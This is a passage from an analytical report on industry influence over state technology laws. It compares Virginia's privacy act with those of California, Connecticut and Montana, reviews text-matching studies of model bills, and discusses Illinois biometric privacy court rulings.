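*Buying Amendments?* (McKay, 2019) starts from interest groups' requests, whereas all these counts start from bills or lobbyists. McKay took the written comments on health reform that nearly 900 interest groups sent to the U.S. Senate Finance Committee in 2009 and linked each group's requests to the legislation. Because the sample includes failed requests, which journalists rarely hear about, it can show what the successful ones had in common. Groups that gave campaign contributions were more successful, and the relationship was strongest for amendments that senators offered in committee.

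McKay theorizes that money matters most when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting bad publicity. She calls the resulting provisions "micro-legislation". An exemption for one kind of product or firm fits that description well, which is a reason to expect her result to carry over to technology laws, though this has not been shown.

McKay's earlier article, *Fundraising for Favors?* (2018), used plagiarism software to compare groups' letters with committee members' amendments and found similar and sometimes identical wording. A related conference paper, *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, estimated that lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for committee members were four times as likely as others to see their requests introduced as amendments. Some of that gap may reflect friendship or shared views, since lobbyists presumably raise money for senators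 who already agree with them. Introduced amendments also may never be enacted. Still, comparing requests with amendments is the right method, and someone could repeat it on Maine's privacy testimony, which the state publishes.

### Copied text

The largest text-matching study is a 2019 investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. It covered nearly a million bills, most of them from 2010 to October 2018, and found more than 10,000 that legislators had copied almost entirely from model bills, templates that interest groups write for legislators to introduce. More than 2,100 of the copies became law, and more than 4,000 benefited industry. The reporters also interviewed over 50 sponsors. Half knew they had sponsored a model bill, while 20 said they didn't know where the text came from or claimed to have written at least part of it.

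Reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills from websites, news coverage and interviews. Software compared each model with every bill that shared a keyword and looked for identical strings of six or more words. It scored each pair from 0 to 100 by the number and length of shared strings, and reporters counted only pairs that scored 80 or higher. The Center for Public Integrity estimates that legislators probably copied another 10,000 lower-scoring bills from models.

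The method misses unpublished model bills and ideas that a legislator has reworded. It would also miss most exemptions. TechNet's edits in New York were a few lines inside someone else's bill, taken from a private redline. A bill like that would get a low score even if a lobbyist had written every word of the insertion. For scope definitions, then, the 1% figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

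Academic work on copied bills mostly concerns the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which promotes pro-business model bills. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013. LSE's *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* describes cosine similarity, which scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1, and cites a 2011 Oklahoma self-defence law that contains whole passages from ALEC's model. Across 12 issues, state laws were more alike where a model bill existed, other things being equal.

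Researchers disagree about which legislators copy model bills. Hertel-Fernandez, in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, found that legislators rely on ALEC's bills when they lack time and resources, especially if they already favour business. But the LSE article cites work by Mary Kroeger in which legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to use such bills. The disagreement matters because Issue One's argument depends on the idea that lobbyists overwhelm small, part-time legislatures.

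Shared wording also has innocent explanations, which are most plausible for definitions. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on "Copycat Legislation," from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* points out that most opioid bills contain the same standard definition of opioids. Agencies borrow text too. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) shows that West Virginia and Utah share text with a template from the organisation TeachAI. Tracing an exemption to a lobbyist requires a letter or redline that requested it, or a sponsor willing to discuss where it came from.

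### AI bills

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, applied text matching to 1,804 AI bills that members of Congress and state legislatures introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They compared the bills with three model bills, from the human resources software company Workday, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and ALEC. They counted a bill as a match if at least ten of a model's sentences, each at least ten words long, were at least 80% similar to text in the bill.

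| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Workday's nine bills are 0.5% of the 1,804 in the sample. This understates the company's importance, because hundreds of the bills deal with deepfakes or set up task forces, and a model bill on employment software would be no use for those. A narrower group of 319 bills covers consumer protection and rules for AI systems. If all nine belong in that group, Workday's share is nearly 3%.

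The American Civil Liberties Union, which co-produced the study with Brown University, had endorsed a bill in Congress that closely follows the Lawyers' Committee model. The researchers still applied the same threshold to all three models, and the civil rights model ranked ahead of the corporate one. Unions also write models, such as the Communications Workers of America's *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), which includes a warning about "Workday Bills".

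Small changes in method affect the counts. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* had earlier reported Workday's language in six state bills. Pham and colleagues confirmed most of these, but Connecticut's fell below their threshold, and they added one from Oklahoma. They also analysed only the latest version of each bill and trimmed the 245 longest to the passages around their keywords, which kept 23% of the words on average. Both choices could have led them to miss copied text. Workday matches fell in 2025, perhaps partly because of bad publicity, as Pham and colleagues suggest, and partly because the data stop in April.

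Whether a bill counts as industry-backed can change. Workday endorsed AB 2930, a California bill on algorithmic discrimination, then changed its position to "support if amended" after legislators altered the text, Pluribus News reported.

### The case for uniform rules

Trade groups don't deny promoting a common text. Kingman told Feathers and Ng that businesses need "predictability and stability" to put privacy protections in place, and Amazon told Reuters that it would prefer a national law to a "patchwork" of state ones. Groups that circulate model bills told Wyloge, Jarvis and Price, reporters at the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting, that a state has no need to reinvent a law that works elsewhere. A company that operates in 22 states does save money if "personal data" means the same thing in all of them. Dave Marsden, who sponsored Virginia's bill, said that nobody else was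 trying to write one.

The case for uniform state laws doesn't favour a lax text over a strict one. Montana provides a rare test of whether uniformity was the coalition's main aim. In 2023 Senator Daniel Zolnikov based his privacy bill on the law Connecticut had passed the year before. According to Zeng and colleagues, Kingman praised the draft in a public hearing while privately urging Zolnikov to drop the Connecticut model, then argued for that model in Maryland three months later. A coalition that mainly wanted matching laws would have been content with Connecticut's text in both states. The coalition seems instead to have asked each state for the mildest version it thought the legislature would accept. Zolnikov refused to drop the model, and even Color of Change calls Montana's law relatively strong.

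## Comparing statute texts: state privacy laws

Dave Marsden, the chief sponsor of Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, told Feathers and Ng that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft. Sponsors rarely disclose this, and his statement is much stronger evidence of who supplied the text than any similarity between bills. But Feathers and Ng do not reproduce the draft, so readers can't tell from their account which definitions Amazon wrote, which it borrowed and which legislators changed later.

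Some borrowing seems certain. EFF (2021), a digital rights group, traced Virginia's bill to the Washington Privacy Act, a proposal in Washington State that large technology companies supported. *Virginia Poised to Enact Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law*, by the lawyers Libin, Marmor and Reynolds (2021), also found ideas from California and the European Union in the bill and concluded that it did not copy any one model. Marsden said that while drafting, he and his colleagues relied heavily on the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, for "neutral answering of questions." Technology companies make up more than 75% of the think tank's funders, although it told Feathers and Ng that large technology companies provide only a small share of its money and that donors don't set its agenda.

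Legislators introduced Virginia's privacy bill on January 13, 2021, and Amazon and Microsoft sent people to testify for it, according to Morning Consult's *Virginia's Privacy Bill Could Be the Blueprint* (2021). The Senate voted 32 to 7 for it and the House 89 to 9, and the governor approved it on March 2. Reuters found that Amazon had increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over five years. The ten-member committee that then advised on implementing the law included a former general counsel of the State Privacy and Security Coalition, the industry group that lobbied on privacy bills across the country, but nobody from a consumer or privacy group.

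California's privacy act is the obvious benchmark for Virginia's definitions because it was the only general state privacy law when Virginia wrote its own. California's legislature passed it in 2018 in response to a proposed ballot question, as Color of Change points out, and voters rewrote much of it in November 2020. The legislature can amend the voters' version by majority vote if the change furthers the law's purposes, which should make a generous new exemption harder to justify. But California's text also has many exemptions, and in a few places Virginia's law covers more.

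### Personal data

The rights in a privacy law apply only to data that the law treats as personal. In Virginia that means information "linked or reasonably linkable to an identified or identifiable natural person". The wording in the Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-575. Definitions*, as of August 2026, matches the Virginia General Assembly's *Consumer Data Protection Act* (2021). California's definition, set out in full in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), also includes information that "relates to" or "describes" someone, and it covers households as well as individuals. Its examples include internet addresses, browsing history, purchase records and the inferences a company draws to build a profile.

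The list matters most for data with no name attached. Suppose a shop's website stores a random number in a cookie, a small file in each visitor's browser, and records the pages that browser opens. California counts a cookie as a "unique identifier" and protects residents "however identified", so the record is personal information and the shop would have very little basis to dispute that. In Virginia, the answer depends on whether the visitor is "identifiable", meaning that someone can "readily" identify them, directly or indirectly. The shop could argue that it has no ready way to find out who the visitor is. It might well lose, because Virginia does not treat data as de-identified if someone could reasonably link it to a device linked to an identifiable person.

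California and Virginia both exempt de-identified data, but they put the company's obligations in different places. California's definition requires the business to take reasonable measures to keep the data anonymous, publicly commit not to re-identify anyone, and bind every recipient by contract. If the business fails to do any one of these, the data counts as personal information again. Virginia's definition depends only on whether someone could reasonably link the data to a person or their device, and a separate section lists the company's obligations. A company that ignored that section would break the law, but it could still argue that the data was de-identified and that residents had no right to see or delete it. Connecticut puts the conditions inside the definition, as California does.

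Pseudonymous data is data from which a company has removed names while separately keeping the key that could restore them. Virginia defines it as a kind of personal data, so the law still covers it. Any relief for companies that hold it has to come from the sections on duties.

California's exemption for public information is arguably broader than Virginia's. Both states exempt government records and anything a business reasonably believes the person or the mass media lawfully made public. California also exempts "lawfully obtained, truthful information that is a matter of public concern", and Virginia has no equivalent. But California's exemption excludes biometric information that a business collected without the person's knowledge, a limit Virginia's lacks. California's 2024 bill also specified that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that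 can output it.

Overall, the two definitions of personal data differ modestly. If Amazon's lobbyist hoped to narrow the law here, the effect was limited.

### Sale and targeted advertising

The definitions of "sale" differ much more. Virginia defines it as an exchange of personal data "for monetary consideration", while California adds "or other valuable consideration". Residents of both states may opt out of the sale of their data, so Californians can also stop transfers made for something of value other than money. Utah's definition is limited to money, like Virginia's. Connecticut, whose law Color of Change groups with Virginia's as industry-drafted, includes "other valuable consideration", as California does.

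Suppose a shoe shop's website lets an advertising company record what each visitor looks at. The company pays no money, but in return it gives the shop reports on its audience and better placement for its ads.

In Virginia, the shop's arrangement is not a sale because no money changed hands. In Connecticut it probably is, because the shop gets valuable reports and placement in exchange for the data. California's law covers the arrangement in two ways. The law firm BCLP's *Retailers Should Consider Whether Behavioral Advertising Is Sale of Information Under CCPA* reasoned that letting an advertising network collect data from a visitor's browser amounts to "making available" that data, one of the acts listed in California's definition of sale. It also doubted that the exception for service providers would protect the shop. The 2020 ballot measure made that analysis less important by adding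 a separate term, "sharing", for transfers used in advertising that follows people between businesses. Sharing includes deals "in which no money is exchanged", so it does not matter what the free reports are worth.

Virginia's law gives residents a separate right to opt out of targeted advertising. If the advertising company uses the browsing records to show shoe ads on other websites, a Virginian can tell the shop to stop supplying them for that purpose. The narrow definition of sale matters when the company uses the records for something else, such as writing market research for other retailers.

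| Partner's use of the browsing records | Virginia | Connecticut | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads on other companies' websites | Not a sale, but residents can opt out of targeted advertising | Probably a sale, and residents can opt out | Sharing, and probably also a sale; residents can opt out |
| Market research for other retailers | Not a sale, and no opt-out applies | Probably a sale, and residents can opt out | Probably a sale, and residents can opt out |

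Virginia's only other opt-out concerns profiling behind major decisions such as loans and housing, so it would not cover market research. The shop would still have to list the kinds of third parties it shares data with in its privacy notice, and it would need consent to process sensitive data such as precise location. The money-only definition therefore removes only the right to opt out when a company trades non-sensitive data for something other than money and for a purpose other than advertising, which is a narrower loss than critics sometimes imply.

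The wording determines what the shop must legally do for a visitor who objects, but not how its website behaves. The shop may find it cheaper to build one opt-out for the whole country, and then Virginians lose nothing from the narrower definition. It may instead estimate where each visitor lives and offer the opt-out only to those in states that require it. Comparing the two statutes can't show which practice is common.

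The scope of the right to opt out of targeted advertising depends on how the law defines the term. In Virginia, an ad counts as targeted only if a company chose it using a person's activity "across nonaffiliated websites or online applications". Ads based on activity within a company's own websites are exempt, as are ads based on a person's current search. The first exemption is clearly valuable to Amazon, which sells advertising in its own store. A Virginian can't use the opt-out to stop Amazon from choosing ads in its store based on what she bought there.

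California's law has the same exemption. Its equivalent term covers only activity across businesses, websites and services other than the one "with which the consumer intentionally interacts". An exemption that suits the company that drafted it can therefore also be one that a legislature chose without that company's help.

Virginia's and California's laws treat corporate groups differently. Virginia counts companies as affiliates if one controls the other or if they share a brand, and its definition of targeted advertising, like Connecticut's, leaves out activity on affiliates' websites. A group that owns a shop, a video service and a fitness app under three different names can therefore combine their records to choose ads, and Virginians have no right to opt out. Passing the records between the three companies isn't a sale either, because Virginia exempts transfers to affiliates. California's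 text refers to "distinctly branded" websites and services, so the fitness app would probably count as a separate business from the shop, and residents could opt out. Virginia's wording also favours groups that own many services over small websites that depend on outside advertising networks.

### Workers and business contacts

California's law protects any resident, while Virginia's excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context. In California, but not Virginia, a warehouse worker can ask her employer for the data it holds about her. The same difference applies to a sales representative whose name and work email address are in another company's marketing database.

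Virginia's act excludes workers through both its definition of "consumer" and the list of exempt data in the Code of Virginia, which includes data that a company processes about its job applicants, employees, agents and contractors. Deleting the employment clause from the definition would therefore help workers very little, much as repealing New York's contract exemption would leave most data-centre power equipment outside the repair law.

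The data exemption applies only as far as the company collects and uses the data for that working relationship, but the exclusion in the definition of "consumer" has no such condition. If an employer sold its staff's home addresses to a marketing firm, the data exemption would no longer apply. The employer could still argue that its staff were acting in an employment context when they supplied the addresses, and so were never consumers.

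Virginia lets consumers opt out of profiling used in decisions to provide or deny certain things, including "employment opportunities." But a job applicant is acting in an employment context, and the data in her application is exempt. The right probably doesn't help someone whose application an employer's software rejected, though it might help someone whom a jobs website never shows a vacancy. Connecticut's law combines this right with the same exemptions, even after a major overhaul in 2025.

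### Thresholds

Virginia's tests depend on how many residents' data a company handles, with a lower threshold for companies that earn most of their revenue from selling it. California covers any for-profit business that meets one of three tests. The first is annual revenue above $25 million, a figure that rises with inflation and reached $26.625 million in January 2025, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024). The second is buying, selling or sharing the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year. The third is earning at least half of revenue from selling or sharing data, however few people the data describes.

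A data seller with 90,000 customers in Virginia that earns 40% of its revenue from selling their data would have no duties under the state's act. It has too few customers to meet the main test, which requires 100,000. It has more than the 25,000 customers required by the alternative test, but that test also requires a company to earn more than half its revenue from selling data. The table shows the result if the same company had 90,000 customers in each of three other states.

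| Law | Tests (meeting one is enough) | Is the data seller covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 100,000 people; or 25,000 people and over 50% of revenue from sales | No |
| California | Revenue above $26.625 million; or buying, selling or sharing data on 100,000 people or households; or 50% of revenue from selling or sharing | Only if its revenue is above $26.625 million |
| Connecticut, until June 2026 | 100,000 people; or 25,000 people and over 25% of revenue from sales | Yes |
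| Connecticut, since July 2026 | 35,000 people; or any sensitive data; or offering any personal data for sale | Yes |
| Montana, until September 2025 | 50,000 people; or 25,000 people and over 25% of revenue from sales | Yes |
| Montana, since October 2025 | 25,000 people; or 15,000 people and over 25% of revenue from sales | Yes |

Virginia's privacy law and Connecticut's 2022 law use the same headcounts to decide which data sellers they cover, but Connecticut requires a smaller share of revenue to come from data sales. A revenue share is a strange measure of harm. Suppose a seller with 90,000 Virginian customers earns $5.5 million of its $10 million revenue from selling data. That is 55%, so Virginia's law applies. If the seller then buys a catering firm with $2.5 million in revenue, data sales fall to 44% of the total and Virginia's law no longer applies, even though the company sells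 just as many records. Connecticut's law would still cover it.

The money-only definition of "sale" also makes the 50% revenue threshold harder to meet. If a company trades data for services, the trade isn't a "sale of personal data" under Virginia's definition, so it doesn't count towards the 50%. The definition therefore limits both which transfers residents can opt out of and which companies must comply.

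Virginia's main test is broader than California's in one respect, because it counts everyone whose data a company handles, not only those whose data it buys, sells or shares. A chain of gyms with 120,000 members and revenue of $10 million that does not buy, sell or share their data falls under Virginia's law but outside California's.

It is unclear how many real data sellers are in the example seller's position, because a seller that concludes it falls below the thresholds does not have to tell anyone.

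### Banks and hospitals

Virginia's privacy law exempts banks subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, along with all the data they hold. California's law exempts only the personal information that financial privacy laws already cover, as Spirion (2020), a data-security company, explains.

The two states differ in a similar way on health care. Virginia exempts every "covered entity or business associate" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Covered entities include hospitals and health insurers, and business associates are companies that handle patient data for them. California exempts the patient data. It exempts a hospital only to the extent that the hospital protects patient information as medical privacy law requires, according to the statute as reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*.

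Virginia's act separately exempts health information that HIPAA protects, whoever holds it, so patient records would stay exempt even if legislators repealed the entity-level exemption for hospitals. That exemption affects only other data, such as a hospital's list of newsletter subscribers or gift shop customers.

The exemption for business associates could be very broad if read literally. A cloud computing company that stores files for one hospital is a business associate, and the act exempts the whole company, not just its hospital work. A court or the attorney general might well reject that reading, but legislators could have prevented the argument by adding "to the extent that", a phrase they used for employment data in the same section.

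California and Virginia both leave charities out of their privacy laws. California's law covers only organisations run for the financial benefit of their owners, while Virginia's exempts nonprofit organisations. Virginia's exemption has grown since 2021 because legislators rewrote the definition of "nonprofit organization" to include political organisations and certain tax-exempt advocacy groups. The scope section, which grants the exemption, hasn't changed.

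### The case for Virginia's wording

Supporters of Virginia's text praise its simplicity. Tom Foulkes of BSA, the software trade association, told Morning Consult that the Washington template behind it is easier for businesses to implement and that Virginia's bill is "more intentional without being more detailed". The bill had ten sections on eight pages, while California's act had 18 sections before voters approved changes to it. The Internet Association, a trade group that represented large technology companies, told The Markup that the law was a "business and consumer friendly approach" for other states to follow.

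Clarity is a good argument for the money-only definition of sale, but a clear definition doesn't have to be narrow. Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored Utah's law, told Feathers and Ng that it began with a call from a lawyer for technology companies, who said his clients wanted "some bright lines". A small shop knows whether it received money, but it may need a lawyer to work out whether free audience reports are "valuable consideration". California's definition of sharing is just as clear and far broader. It covers any transfer of data to a third party for advertising that follows people between businesses.

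Marsden called the bill "first and foremost a consumer protection bill", according to Government Technology's *Virginia Data Protection Proposal Will Land on Governor's Desk* (2021). It gave Virginians the right to see, correct and delete their data. Only one other state gave people these rights under a general privacy law. The choice in 2021 was probably between this text and no law. Marsden said that privacy groups were "asleep at the switch" while the bill went through. The groups reply that they knew about the bill but couldn't fight in every state at once.

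Consumer groups objected before the governor signed the bill. The Consumer Federation of America suggested renaming it the "business data protection act" in *Virginia Legislature, Ignoring Consumer Groups, Steamrolls Bad Privacy Bill toward Enactment* (2021). Days later, the federation and four other groups asked the governor to veto the bill or send it back for reconsideration in 2022 (Consumer Federation of America, 2021).

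EFF described bills of this type as "full of carveouts", but its detailed complaints were mostly that people couldn't sue, that companies could avoid a case by fixing the violation, and that companies could charge more to customers who opted out. An EFF activist told Morning Consult that she also wanted limits on what companies may collect. Most of these objections would have remained even if Virginia had adopted California's definitions word for word. Virginia's definitions reduced residents' protection somewhat, but critics in 2021 seem to have thought that weak enforcement reduced it more.

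Industry groups then asked other states to match Virginia's law. The State Privacy and Security Coalition urged Hawaii not to pass its privacy bill because it differed too much from Virginia's, and the Internet Association asked Minnesota to "mirror" the Virginia law. Zeng and colleagues found that lobbyists routinely supply bill text that closely resembles Virginia's law.

The phrase "financial institution or data subject to", followed by a reference to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, appears in Virginia's 2021 act, in the Montana Legislature (2023) bill that created that state's privacy law, and in the Connecticut text that legislators deleted in 2025. But the states have never all used the same definition of sale, so a company operating in both Virginia and Connecticut has to be able to honour Connecticut's broader definition. It benefits from Virginia's narrower one only if it gives Virginians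 less protection.

### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

Montana and Connecticut both deleted the shared phrase in 2025 and replaced it with an exemption for the data that the federal financial privacy law protects. Connecticut's attorney general had asked for the change in reports published in 2024 and 2025. Gia Kim, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, attributes it to concern that businesses such as payday lenders and car dealers were escaping state privacy laws, which legislators had not intended. (Kim (2025), in *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*, compares the old and new law clause by clause.)

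A car dealer that arranges loans can count as a financial institution under the federal law. Connecticut's law used to exempt everything such a dealer held, including records of people who took a test drive or browsed its website and never applied for a loan. The state law now covers those records if the dealer meets one of the law's thresholds. Loan applications are still exempt because federal law protects them.

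RMAI's *Connecticut Privacy Act Amended* (2025), an alert from a trade association for debt buyers and collectors, warned members that financial firms other than banks were losing their exemption in both states. Banks remained exempt because both legislatures added new entity-level exemptions when they removed the old one. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) exempts banks, credit unions, insurers, and securities brokers and advisers. To qualify, a bank or its affiliate must be "only and directly engaged in financial activities", be supervised by a regulator, and have a programme to comply with that regulator's rules on personal data. Insurers and their affiliates are exempt without conditions, whatever the affiliates do.

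An amended version of the Montana Legislature's *SB 297* (2025) exempts a bank's affiliate that is "principally" engaged in financial activities, while Connecticut exempts only affiliates that do nothing else. Montana's exemption for nonprofits now covers only those that fight insurance fraud, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Amendments to the Montana Consumer Data Privacy Act Bring Big Changes* (2025), and the law's new protections for minors apply to companies of any size.

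Montana's thresholds are lower than Virginia's, but even after a large cut, its main threshold is higher as a share of population. Virginia's main threshold of 100,000 consumers is a little over 1% of its population, Connecticut's new threshold of 35,000 is about 1%, and Montana's new threshold of 25,000 is more than 2%. A company with five million customers spread evenly across the US population would have about 130,000 in Virginia, 54,000 in Connecticut and 17,000 in Montana. It would meet the main threshold in Virginia and Connecticut but not in Montana, although Montana's alternative test would cover it if more than a quarter of its revenue came from selling data.

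Connecticut's other new tests for coverage matter more than its threshold for the number of consumers. Since July 2026, its law has applied to any company that handles sensitive data, unless it does so only to complete payments, and to any company that offers personal data for sale. Sensitive data now includes information about disabilities and medical treatment, as well as financial account logins. A gym with 400 members that keeps notes on their injuries would probably be covered.

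Connecticut also kept its broad definition of sale, so the shoe shop from the earlier example may now fall under the law however few customers it has, because it trades browsing data for services. Kim makes the same point about small businesses that use targeted advertising. This is the best evidence for the industry's argument that broad definitions burden small firms, and it seems unlikely that legislators wanted to regulate every gym. Foley & Lardner's *Connecticut Dramatically Expands Its Data Privacy Act* (2026) warned businesses that they "may now be covered" even if they never were before. The statute's text doesn't show how many of them know this, or whether the attorney general will pursue the small ones.

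Amendments in both states left some exemptions in place. Connecticut still excludes workers and exempts ads based on activity on a company's own websites. Virginia has not changed its 2021 thresholds or its exemptions for banks and hospitals. Its legislators have instead added protections, including rules on children's data and minors' use of social media, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. A 2025 Virginia law bars companies from "obtaining, disclosing, selling, or disseminating" identifiable reproductive or sexual health information without consent. Because the law covers disclosing as well as selling, it applies whether or not anyone pays for the information.

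Maryland's 2024 act is stricter mainly because it adds new duties for companies, though it also lowers the headcount threshold to 35,000 and covers nonprofits. Color of Change highlights a ban on selling sensitive data and a rule that companies may collect only what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a product or service that the customer requested. Under such a rule, the shoe shop would have to explain why someone browsing for shoes needs an advertising company to record it, whether or not the exchange counted as a sale. Kim reports that Connecticut, Colorado and Oregon considered copying Maryland's approach in 2025 but did not.

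## Court rulings: the Illinois biometric law

People in Illinois can sue under their state's biometric law, and since 2015 their suits have forced judges to decide what many of its exemptions mean. Virginia's privacy law leaves some questions open, such as whether a cloud company that stores files for one hospital is exempt for all its other work, and Virginians can't take those questions to court themselves.

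The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) requires a company to get a written release before it collects someone's biometric data. The company must first explain in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell it. Legislators justified the Act in its findings by noting that people can change a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint.

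Two definitions set the Act's scope. A "biometric identifier" is a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. The next five sentences exclude photographs, signatures, physical descriptions such as hair colour, donated organs, X-rays and some health care data, among other things. "Biometric information" is any information based on an identifier and used to identify a person, however a company converts or stores it. This definition excludes "information derived from items or procedures excluded under the definition of biometric identifiers". A later section exempts certain financial institutions and government contractors.

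Legislators narrowed these definitions while considering the bill in 2008. The February draft gave an open-ended list of identifiers, and an early definition of biometric information did not exclude derived data. Courts later traced these drafts in their rulings but did not identify anyone who asked for the changes, so it is unclear whether industry requested them.

### Seven years without a ruling

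Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or for actual losses if they are greater. A company that loses may also have to pay the plaintiff's legal fees. A single claim is hardly worth a lawyer's time unless it is part of a large class action. The Illinois Supreme Court made suing easier in 2019, when it held in *Rosenbach* that a person need not show any harm beyond the violation itself (Proskauer 2019).

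Although the Act gave people a right to sue, the Illinois State Bar Association (2016) reported that there was still no published case law interpreting it eight years after it passed. In 2010, Facebook launched Tag Suggestions, which proposed names for the faces in users' photos. Until the first suits over the feature in 2015, Facebook could rely on its own reading of the photograph exclusion because nobody had challenged it.

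### Do photographs exempt face scans?

Facebook, Google and the photo-printing site Shutterfly all used similar software. When someone uploaded a picture, the software located each face, computed a numerical template and compared it with stored ones. Some of the people pictured had no account with the company and had not agreed to anything.

The companies didn't deny that the Act covers scans of face geometry. They argued that it covers only scans of people who are physically present:

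1. Photographs are not biometric identifiers.
2. Data derived from an excluded item is not biometric information, so data derived from a photograph isn't either.
3. If the same data could still count as an identifier, the exclusion in step 2 would achieve nothing, because everything it removed would return as a "scan of face geometry".
4. "Scan" must therefore mean a scan taken in person.

The legislative findings gave this reading some support because their examples were finger scans at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. Legislators had also considered the phrase "records or scans" and kept only "scans".

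Norberg, the plaintiff in the first Shutterfly case, replied that the argument would leave the statute with nothing to cover. In a passage reproduced in the National Law Review's *Biometrics* (2015), he argued that every identifier on the list starts with "the initial capture of a photograph or recording". He overstated this a little, because on the companies' reading the statute would still cover a fingerprint reader in a shop. But that device also works by capturing an image, and it is hard to say why that image should count when an uploaded one doesn't.

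The judge let Norberg's case go ahead in December 2015. Shutterfly settled the following spring on undisclosed terms, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Judge James Donato rejected the same argument from Facebook five months later, in the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2016). The Act lists photographs beside writing samples and tattoo descriptions, which he took to be older, non-digital things. He concluded that "photographs" meant paper prints, not image files uploaded to the internet. He also noted that scanners often work from images, so a blanket exclusion for images would substantially undercut the law. *Facebook Gets Bad Ruling In Face-Scanning Privacy Case* (2016), on Eric Goldman's blog, described his reading as "fancy footwork" with awkward statutory language, which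 seems fair because nothing in the text limits the word to paper.

Judge Edmond Chang reached the same result without that distinction in the Northern District of Illinois' *Rivera et al v. Google, Inc* (2017), which has the fullest reasoning of the group. He asked whether the company had made a set of measurements of a listed body part that is used to identify someone. The source of the measurements did not matter, just as a fingerprint is a fingerprint whether it is taken in ink or digitally. The words "derived from" appear only in the definition of biometric information, and legislators could easily have put them in the definition of biometric identifier too.

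Chang also explained why the photograph exclusion could not support Google's larger theory. Some of the Act's exclusions are true exceptions, which remove something the definition would otherwise cover, such as a face scan of a patient awaiting facial surgery. Others only clarify, such as the exclusion for written signatures, which the definition would not have covered anyway. Because the list mixes the two, Chang would not infer from the word "photographs" that legislators meant to exempt everything made from a photograph. A company that only stores pictures doesn't break the law, and neither does a journalist who records a voice without making a voiceprint.

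Google objected that, under this reading, people who organise family photos on a home computer would be breaking the law. Chang doubted that, but added that even if the objection were good, it would be a reason to amend the Act, not to depart from its plain meaning.

The companies' argument from the text came closest to winning in the second Shutterfly case, *Monroy v. Shutterfly, Inc.* (2017), in the Northern District of Illinois. Judge Joan Gottschall fully accepted steps 1 and 2, so data taken from a photograph could not be biometric information. But she concluded that it could still be an identifier, because legislators who had listed the inclusions and exclusions in such detail would probably have mentioned an in-person requirement if they wanted one. She also cited demonstrations in which researchers recreated fingerprints from public photographs, which weakened Shutterfly's claim that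 the other items on the list require the person to be present.

These were all early rulings, in which judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' account of the software was true, and federal trial judges do not have to follow each other's rulings. However, an Illinois state judge agreed with the federal judges in 2021, in a case against the facial recognition company Clearview AI. A 2016 proposal to write the in-person requirement into the Act stalled a day after it was introduced.

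### The case for the companies' reading

In *The Death of Plain Meaning*, a student note in a University of Iowa law journal, Myers (2025) argues that Google was right. The note focuses on *Sosa v. Onfido*, a 2022 case about software that compares a customer's selfie with the photo on a driving licence. The judge agreed that photographs are not identifiers and that data derived from them is not biometric information, but then asked whether the software had scanned the customer's face geometry, and held that it plausibly had. Myers thinks the judge should have stopped before that last question. On this view, courts reached a result legislators would have liked by rewriting the law.

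This argument has the same gap that Chang found in Google's. Myers treats the photograph as an excluded "procedure", but only one of the two definitions excludes derived data, and the plaintiffs were relying on the other. Myers also points out that most face scanning in 2001 worked from photographs. If so, the legislators who listed scans of face geometry in 2008 were probably thinking of software like Onfido's.

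The companies have a point about step 3, because under the judges' reading the exclusion of derived data exempts little more than a written description that someone compiles from a photo. The exclusion also creates a loophole for companies. Chang valued the definition of biometric information because it stops a company from avoiding the Act by converting a fingerprint into an ID number. If nothing derived from a photograph can be biometric information, as Gottschall accepted, that protection may not apply to a number calculated from a photo-based template. The company would still need a release for the template itself.

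To keep the companies from winning future cases, Myers recommends amending the Act to cover photographs from which software extracts biometric data. Myers also criticises a 2025 Illinois bill that would exempt vehicle safety technology. By contrast, Washington's biometric law expressly excludes data generated from photographs. The comparison supports the judges' rulings because it shows that a legislature can easily exclude face templates if it wants to.

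### The $650 million settlement

By 2018 Facebook was arguing that its software did not scan face geometry because it had learned on its own to tell faces apart and did not explicitly measure eyes or noses. Its expert said the program would compute a "face signature" even from a picture of something other than a face. The plaintiffs answered with a Facebook research paper describing how the system first locates the eyes, the tip of the nose and the mouth. In the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2018), Judge Donato left that dispute to a jury but ruled that "geometry" ordinarily means an arrangement of parts, so a scan of face geometry need not measure distances or angles.

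Donato also rejected Facebook's argument that it should owe no damages because it had reasonably believed that the Act excluded data from photographs. This matters to any company relying on an exemption, because he held that a mistake about the law is probably no defence to the $1,000 award for negligence, though it might prevent the $5,000 one.

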